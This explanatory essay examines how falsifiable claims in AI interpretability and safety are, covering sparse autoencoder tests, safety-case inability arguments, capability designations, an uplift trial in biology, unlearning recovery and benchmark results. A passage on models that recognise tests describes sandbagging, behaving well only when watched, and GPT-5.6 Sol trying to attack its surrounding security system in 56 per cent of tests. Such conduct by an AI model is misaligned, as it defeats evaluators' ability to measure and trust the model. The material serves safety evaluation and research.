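Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this method much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For the larger models, the descriptions of features scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, while the gap was wider for the small models. The scores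 fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise instead of consistent inputs for each token, so the scoring method does reject some features.

The descriptions of features in the random models could still be accurate. Even an untrained network passes on information about which word it has received, so a feature may respond to "the". Most features in the random models responded to only one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues' result shows that people can accurately describe a network's features even when the network has not learned them. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

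Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial states from 3,200 known directions to check which ones the autoencoders found. In their more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the states. However, three of the types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The features the autoencoders found were almost all among the most common. A feature's absence from an autoencoder's list is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it, especially if the feature is rare.

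Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models and restricted part of the autoencoder to random values. They report these scores for restricted and normal autoencoders:

| Measure | Restricted | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the state | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

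They conclude that good scores on these measures do not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it looks, because the restricted version that came closest to the normal one could still learn a good deal. Its directions started at random and could move until their cosine similarity to the starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to one that training has found, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional internal state of one of the models they used typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

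Directions that stayed completely random did worse at rebuilding the state (0.58) and at changing facts (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal version). They matched the normal version at predicting a concept from a single feature (both scored 0.70 at one setting). With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The RAVEL scores are still a reason for caution about interventions, since random directions changed facts more than half as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the measures, not rejecting sparse autoencoders.

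### Testing an explanation of a whole network

Some researchers try to explain everything a small network does by writing a program that people can read and claiming that the network computes the same thing. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four conditions, or axioms, that such a claim must meet. They divide the network and the program into the same number of steps. They also require one set of functions, called α, to translate the network's internal states into the program's terms, and another, called γ, to translate back. The axioms say that at each step:

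- the network and the program have reached matching results when both have run from the beginning;
- the program's step gives the matching result when it starts from the network's previous state;
- the network's final answer stays the same if the program replaces all the steps so far;
- the final answer stays the same if the program replaces this step alone.

Each must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε for inputs of a stated kind. If sᵢ is the network's state after step i, and hᵢ is the program's version of that step, the second axiom is

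P(αᵢ(sᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁))) ≥ 1 − ε

A tester can run the network on many inputs, count how often its behavior violates the explanation, and calculate a confidence interval for the error rate. Once the researchers have fixed a maximum error rate, ε, an interval entirely above ε refutes the explanation.

Palumbo and colleagues applied this to a network that decides whether ten conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", can all hold at once. The conditions involve at most five variables, so there are at most 32 combinations of true and false. In their explanation, the early layers parse the conditions and the later layers test combinations.

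Single-step checks are not enough because small errors can accumulate over many steps, as they seem to in the Tower of Hanoi. Two earlier approaches, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, compare final outputs after interventions but usually do not check directly that the intermediate results match. An explanation could therefore pass even if the network reaches its answers by a different route.

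Palumbo and colleagues say their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient. One reason for doubt is that α, like a probe, may do part of the computation itself if it is complicated enough. The agreement would then be weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang's control task addresses this problem for ordinary probes.

Under the definition used in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid explanation of a network's mechanism must make testable predictions, refer to real things inside the network and trace its causes step by step. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out that the right test depends on the claim. Mathematics can refute the claim that a model has a certain symmetry, an experiment can refute the claim that models of some kind cannot do a task, and a user study can refute the claim that people can predict what a model will do.

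### Rating methods and rating claims

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four kinds of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
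| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must first identify concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base its decision on them. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the decision improves. Attention here means maps of how much weight a model gives each earlier token. None of the four meets all three standards.

These ratings are rough, and Lee and colleagues give little argument for the ones on attention and probing. Probing counts as reproducible if repeating the same test gives the same result, but a larger probe may lead to a different conclusion, as Hewitt and Liang's results show.

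Falsifiability is also a property of claims, not methods. The same attention map could lead to a claim that may be too vague to refute, such as "this map shows what the model was thinking about", and to one that can be tested, such as "deleting the five words with the most attention will change the answer more often than deleting five random ones". Lee and colleagues also say that causal explanations often fail to be falsifiable, partly because they break down on new kinds of input. But an explanation that wrongly predicted what would happen on those inputs has been falsified, so it was falsifiable. They also object that several explanations can fit the same results. That is a separate problem, and the solution is to find an input on which those explanations disagree, as with the male teacher.

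### Exploring before testing

Researchers can reply that interpretability is a young field and that strict tests may make people abandon good ideas too early. They need some idea of what might be in a network before they can write a precise hypothesis about it, and browsing through neurons, maps and features is one way to get ideas. Leavitt and Morcos agree that intuition is "an indispensable first step", and add that a method can be useful for suggesting hypotheses even if other methods have to test them. Popper put no restrictions on where a conjecture comes from, and Lakatos would have allowed researchers to keep working on a promising idea after early failures.

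This is a good reason to explore, but not to present the findings as established. Many of the tests are also easy to run. Adebayo and colleagues needed little more than random weights and a rank correlation to show that some popular saliency maps did not depend on what the network had learned. By then, other researchers were already applying saliency methods to medical images, where a misleading map could harm patients.

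Searching through many features makes chance findings more likely, so an idea must be tested on different texts from the ones that led to it. Suppose a researcher looks through 70,000 features and finds one that seems to respond to lies. The researcher can write down that description, decide how often it must be right, and then test it on new texts, including true statements about the same subjects. If the feature responds just as strongly to the true statements, it is detecting the subject rather than lies.

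## Showing that a network lacks dangerous or deleted knowledge

Before releasing a model, a company may need to show that the model could not help somebody attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. Inspecting the network's internal state cannot yet settle this. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, judged interpretability methods too coarse for a cautious argument that a model is safe. Companies therefore rely mostly on showing that the model fails tests of dangerous abilities.

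From these failures they infer an inability claim, which says that a particular model cannot do a particular thing and is safe in that respect. The claim covers every user u and every strategy s:

∀u ∀s ¬H(u, s)

H(u, s) means that user u can cause the harm by following strategy s with the model's help. As with "no prompt works", one success refutes the claim, but no number of failures proves it.

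Clymer and colleagues want an inability claim to hold in any realistic setting, even if somebody publishes the weights and removes every restriction. An attacker could then train the network further, and with enough training on the right texts, a large network could probably learn almost any dangerous subject. The claim therefore has to assume realistic limits on the attacker's time, money and data, because without them it would be false of nearly every model.

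### The parts of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Clymer and colleagues adapted it to AI, and their inability argument has six parts:

1. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists strategies that could cause the harm.
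2. The team designs *proxy tasks*, safe tasks that a model must be able to do if it can carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

The first three parts form a *modus tollens*. If a model could guide a terrorist through building a biological weapon, it could answer basic questions about such weapons. If it can't answer them, it can't guide the terrorist. An easier proxy task makes this argument stronger, because failing it is better evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. But a model that passes an easy task may still be harmless; the developer just can't use that task to argue that it is harmless.

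The fourth part is the hardest to support. Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best method available, but they say it could miss an ability if the model solves the task with a different strategy from the one demonstrated, the training goes wrong, or there are too few examples. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Developers can estimate how often fine-tuning works by testing it on positive controls, such as models with deliberately hidden abilities.

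*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed safety case for cyberattacks. The developer begins with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers check this claim with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the AI model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. To tell which score would matter, they also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices score with only the internet.

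How hard testers must try depends on the attacker. If the attacker is sophisticated, testers should improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, fine-tune the model, and continue until more effort brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, testers whose company wants to release the model may choose tasks the model does badly on. A hostile government may have a private collection of security flaws to train the model with, and intelligence agencies may keep some methods of attack secret.

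At several points, the template needs a claim that a list is complete. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume, without giving evidence, that the only main sources of a misleadingly low score are too little effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. Developers can replace "no strategy works" with a list of strategies that they test, but they still need the universal claim that the list leaves out nothing important, and the test results do not support that claim.

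They also suggest giving each claim a probability instead of treating it as simply true. Small doubts then add up quickly. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of Clymer and colleagues' six parts, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74 per cent.

The model may still be harmless if one part fails, but the argument no longer shows it.

### A margin for later improvement

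A model that fails today may succeed next month with better software around it. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, improved models' performance without changing their weights. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety. Developers test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone, and also test it on easier versions of the task. If the model can manage nothing harder than the second-easiest version, the margin is the gap between that version and the real attack.

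The margin helps only if developers can estimate how much future improvements will add to a model's capabilities. Clymer and colleagues thought GPT-2 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but found it difficult to rule out that better tools could make a model dangerous after release. When retesting shows that a released model is dangerous, its developers can withdraw it only if they have not published the weights.

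Margins also shrink as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to very powerful systems, because a model that could do half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments and later ones on arguments that safeguards prevent harm, which Clymer and colleagues call control arguments.

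### Presuming danger until tests rule it out

In response to shrinking margins, developers now sometimes treat a model as dangerous until tests rule out a dangerous ability, whereas they used to treat it as harmless until tests showed one. According to a summary of Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require ASL-3, its third tier of safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards.

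OpenAI took a similar position on hacking in December 2025. It told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Its models' best score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in about three months.

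The level above High is Critical. A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

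When a company says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it is describing the limits of its evidence, and the model may still lack that capability. For example, a perfect score on known security flaws removes a reason to think the model is harmless, but the model might still fail to find new flaws.

OpenAI made the stronger claim in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI made a second test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system, again using flaws it had found.

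These successes are much better evidence than a high test score, because the training data could not have contained an attack on a flaw that nobody had reported. They refute the claim that Astra cannot find and exploit such flaws. They support the full Critical designation less directly, because the first definition requires success against many critical systems and OpenAI described attacks on only a few. The company said it based its conclusion on the whole investigation.

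No developer could meet the "cannot rule out" standard if it were taken literally, because no finite set of tests can rule out an ability completely. The standard does at least remove the reward for careless testing, and it becomes usable when the developer says how strong the evidence must be, for example that the tests would detect the ability in 95 per cent of models that had it. OpenAI did not say in either announcement what result would have let it rule out Critical.

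It also has a drawback when the model or the user is in fact harmless. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

After the designation, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous abilities, so it argued that it could control their use. It limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company needed further barriers because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

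### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic still claims that its recent models lack a dangerous capability, but the threshold is now more demanding. Its CB-1 level covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. It says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

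An argument from specific weaknesses is better than one from a low overall score because it shows what the model lacks that the harmful project requires. It is also easier to refute, since a tester can check whether better prompts or tools remove the weaknesses. But the result for Opus 5.5 depends heavily on the assessment of Mythos 5.1, so an error in the Mythos assessment could carry over.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 notes that the determination relied heavily on tests involving people. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Tests with people can show more about real use, but they take longer, so a company may find it hard to repeat them for every new model.

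The meaning of the claim also depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 once described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. The revised text describes one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but if the new description is more demanding, "this model is below CB-2" now rules out less. A model that helped a moderately resourced team without replacing its specialists would have refuted the old claim but not the new one.

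METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release for effects on AI research, using five tasks over ten business days. METR states that it did not set out to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds, so this outside testing does not settle the question.

Anthropic did not rest its safety case for Opus 5.5 on inability alone. It also gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version of Mythos available for general use. Anthropic's September report on misuse helps explain this precaution. In it, Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. It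 said that it could no longer give this assurance for current models, according to the Greek news site myportal.gr in *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. A model could still be below the threshold without this assurance, but there is little margin.

### Models that recognise a test

All these arguments assume that a model does about as well in a test as it would for a determined user. This assumption can fail if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or if it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, and might have stronger hidden abilities.

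A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it holds back, so failure is weaker evidence of inability when the model might be holding back. Running more tests of the same kind does not help if the model recognises them all as tests, since the failures have the same cause.

Evidence of good conduct is also weaker when a model can recognise tests, because it might behave well only when it suspects one. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security system instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved or just better at recognising the test. The result fits both explanations, though the tests could have revealed bad conduct, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

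### A trial with 153 beginners

A model that knows the relevant science may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

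The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The five tasks covered skills needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three formed the core series: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

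Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models either more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (about 12 per cent of the other group) and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling (about 17 per cent).

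These figures serve as detection rates. Suppose somebody thought it equally likely that language models had no effect and that they doubled the odds of finishing. If the test also gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, a result without statistical significance multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by

(1 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.67,

which lowers its probability from 50 to 40 per cent. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22 per cent. It uses only the fact that the result was not significant. That the group with language models did slightly worse counts a little more against a large benefit.

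Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5 per cent. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times on each task is unlikely, but a doubling and no effect at all both remain possible. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

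The models did seem to help by other measures. In the group with language models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked across four tasks. Assembling DNA went less well, partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

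The trial is stronger evidence against some forecasts. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with language models, or about 21 of the 77, would complete the core sequence. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million, so the prediction would be refuted under Popper's rule for improbable results. But the forecasters had also predicted 12 per cent for the internet group, so they expected language models to multiply the rate by 2.25, which the trial does not exclude. They overestimated how easy the work was, but the trial does not show whether they also overestimated how much the models would help.

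The result does not show that the models lacked the knowledge. The people with access had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of them never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. An expert might have recognised the wrong sequences and asked again. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more of the same use might not have helped. The companies had switched off their safety classifiers for the trial, so they do not explain the low completion rates.

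The trial also doesn't cover everything an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with newer ones arriving only in the last weeks, so the result is not direct evidence about models released since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

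### Deleting knowledge from a trained model

If a model has dangerous knowledge, developers can try *unlearning*, which aims to delete selected knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's errors on the unwanted texts. Developers then test the model on questions about those texts. If it fails them, they may claim that the knowledge is gone.

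The claim that a network lacks some knowledge is about what its weights contain, but a failed question shows only that this question no longer produces the answer. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects relevant to weapons, and on new biology questions. Simply rewording the questions, or adding five sample questions to the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy must have started below 10 per cent to rise that much, while random guessing on questions with four options scores 25 per cent. On such questions, the model must therefore have been avoiding the right answers or not choosing an option at all, and neither is good evidence that it had lost the knowledge.

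A model may also retain knowledge that reworded prompts fail to elicit. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent to try to delete information from the model Yi-6B. Four methods of recovering the information without retraining then failed, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Retraining restored accuracy to 78.21 per cent, compared with 78.90 per cent before the deletion. Someone who had tried only prompts might have concluded that the deletion had worked.

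Recovery after retraining does not always refute a claim of deletion, however, because the retraining may have taught the model the facts again. A fair test must use texts that do not contain or imply the answers, and it needs a second model for comparison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes the unlearned model on harmless texts that do not overlap with the deleted ones, and compares it with a model trained from the start without the deleted texts. Ideally, the same fine-tuning would not make that second model produce the missing content. If only the unlearned model produces it, the content must have survived the deletion. If both do, the fine-tuning or the remaining training data may have supplied it.

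Unlearned models tend to recover the deleted content. The paper attributes much of this to syntax, or sentence structure, so a text can bring back deleted knowledge even if it is about a different subject. Doshi and Stickland also found that training on unrelated data restored performance almost completely.

Training a large model from the start just for comparison is expensive. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) uses a cheaper standard. The researchers retrain a model on some of the deleted facts and test it on others, called V, that it could not work out from the first set. They do the same with the original model and calculate

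recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

If the unlearned model reaches 60 per cent accuracy and the original 75, the recovery rate is 0.8. A model that had truly lost the facts would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so the natural target here is a rate of 0.33 rather than zero.

For knowledge from the original training, accuracy after retraining was close to its earlier level with every method they tested. They concluded that most of the information was "hidden, not removed from the weights". They might have deleted too gently, to avoid harming the model's other abilities, so they also tried deletion so strong that accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent. Accuracy on the deleted facts was still high after retraining.

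These studies refute the claim that particular methods deleted particular knowledge from the models tested, but they do not show that deletion is impossible. They also show that someone with the weights can undo much of what these methods achieve, and that a developer who claims deletion should publish the results of retraining the model as well as of questioning it.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

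Developers can instead remove dangerous texts before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this for models with public weights and presents the resulting safeguards as tamper-resistant. In principle, filtering has a clear advantage over unlearning, because retraining on harmless data can't uncover something the model never learned. Unlearning researchers in effect use a filtered model as their standard of comparison.

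A developer who has filtered the training data can support a claim that the model lacks certain knowledge with evidence of what went into the model, as well as the questions it failed. "The training data contained no instructions for making this weapon" is a claim about a finite collection, so a complete check could settle it. In practice, a program has to do the checking, and it may miss some documents.

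Even a perfect filter would not prove an inability claim, because the model might work out a missing fact from harmless ones. Testers therefore still need to question and retrain a filtered model. An attacker with the weights could also train it on the missing texts. A filter makes this harder only to the extent that teaching a model something new takes more data and effort than uncovering what it already knows. A user can paste the missing texts into the prompt or let the model look them up on the web, so a test of the model without its tools does not support a claim about a product that includes them.

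## Claims that neural networks in general cannot do something

A company's safety case makes a claim about one model. Other people make claims about a whole class of systems, such as "neural networks cannot reason" or "no language model can understand what it reads". If D(n, t) means that network n can do task t, such a claim has the form

∀n ¬D(n, t)

Like other universal claims, a claim that neural networks cannot do something can be refuted by a single success, so it matters which networks the claim covers. "Current networks" refers to different systems every year, "networks trained only on text" excludes models that also learn from pictures, and "neural networks" includes every network anyone will ever build.

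People support such claims with failed tests, definitions or mathematical proofs. A new model can overturn a claim based on failed tests. If the claim follows from a definition, no model can overturn it, but it may be of little use for predicting what models will do. A theorem holds for every network that meets its assumptions, so anyone applying it to real networks has to check whether they meet them.

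### Old failures cited against new systems

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers were *underclaiming*, or reporting AI systems as less capable than the evidence showed. His main example concerns SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages. One question asked which quarterback had played in a certain Super Bowl at 38. A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" changed its answer after they added a sentence about another quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl".

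Later systems coped much better. The scores below give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one:

| Passages | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| With a random misleading sentence | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| With the most damaging sentence | 39 | 64 | 69 |

In two years the error on the altered passages had fallen by about half. Yet researchers went on citing the 2017 result as if it described newer systems. Bowman's example is an award-winning 2020 paper that cited it for a claim about "current deep learning systems". The table refutes the claim that neural networks must do as badly as ReasoNet did, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that misleading sentences still hurt their performance, since XLNet lost 20 points to the most damaging ones.

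Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models trained on large amounts of text. None of the ten studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and about two years at a conference later that year. A reader who surveys such papers will therefore compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

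A delay in testing newer models can reverse the conclusion. In one common-sense test, the system has to decide what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". BERT did slightly worse than chance on a set of these problems, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with nearly the same code, scored 96 per cent.

Some test sets also produce low scores by design. In adversarial data collection, people write questions while a model tries to answer them, and the organisers keep the questions it gets wrong. A model that answers 99 per cent of all questions correctly would score zero on a set of 1,000 questions collected from the other 1 per cent. A similar model will also do badly, because it tends to make the same mistakes. Bowman points out that a careful person could score zero on a set made the same way, since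 people often disagree about the right answer. Such a set can help researchers find weaknesses, but the score does not measure how common those weaknesses are.

Bowman agrees that hype is also a serious problem. He worries that researchers may play down what systems can do, hoping to discourage harmful uses. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

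### Limits that fell in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. The problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent.

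The first and last figures come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Faulty problems may have lowered earlier scores, but they can't explain the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had correctly answered all 12 corrected problems as well as the two or three it got credit for, it would have solved only about 15 of the remaining 43, or 35 per cent.

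Contamination is a more serious possibility, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has some of the problems with their solutions. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The model solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Memorised solutions would produce the opposite pattern, though Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. Astra's 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the new version. At least 13 of the 41 must come from the 20 held back, and Astra missed at most one of them. If Epoch AI has kept those problems from OpenAI, memorised solutions cannot explain the score.

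The second limit concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking computer games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers accepted a game only if at least two members of the public completed it on first sight. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March 2026 release, scored 0.50 per cent.

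This figure is easy to misread as the share of games that Opus 4.6 could finish. For a level that a typical successful player finishes in h moves and the model in a moves, the model's score is

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes four times as many moves as the person gets about 6 per cent for the level. The testers also stop a model when it has used five times the human number, so a slower solution scores zero. Later levels count for more than early ones. The score of 0.50 per cent showed that Opus 4.6 hardly ever played with anything like human efficiency, and left open whether it could have finished more games with unlimited moves.

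It also did not show what the model could do with help. The foundation hired researchers to develop a *harness* using a few of the public games. A harness is software that manages a model's input and memory. In one other public game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with such a harness. In another, it scored zero both ways. The foundation leaves such results out of its official ranking because they partly measure the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

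By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent, against a previous record of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). In September, less than six months after the release, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that lets every model keep notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8.

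These results refute the claims that no neural network can solve these problems and that none can play these games as efficiently as people, but they do not by themselves refute the claim that no neural network can reason. That claim implies nothing about a game without the further assumption that winning requires reasoning. When a network wins, a sceptic can reject this assumption and say that the game can be won without reasoning. The sceptic is then using the freedom that Duhem described, but against the network instead of in its favour.

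There is some evidence of shortcuts in both cases. FrontierMath marks only the final answer. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, accepted the models' solutions as valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so it may have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor. These results are consistent with training aimed at that type of game, but they are only weak evidence about Astra.

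When ARC Prize released the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After Astra's success, it repeated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world. But ARC Prize also reported that it had been wrong to expect models to need many more moves than people even in games they could complete. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

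### A bet on five pictures

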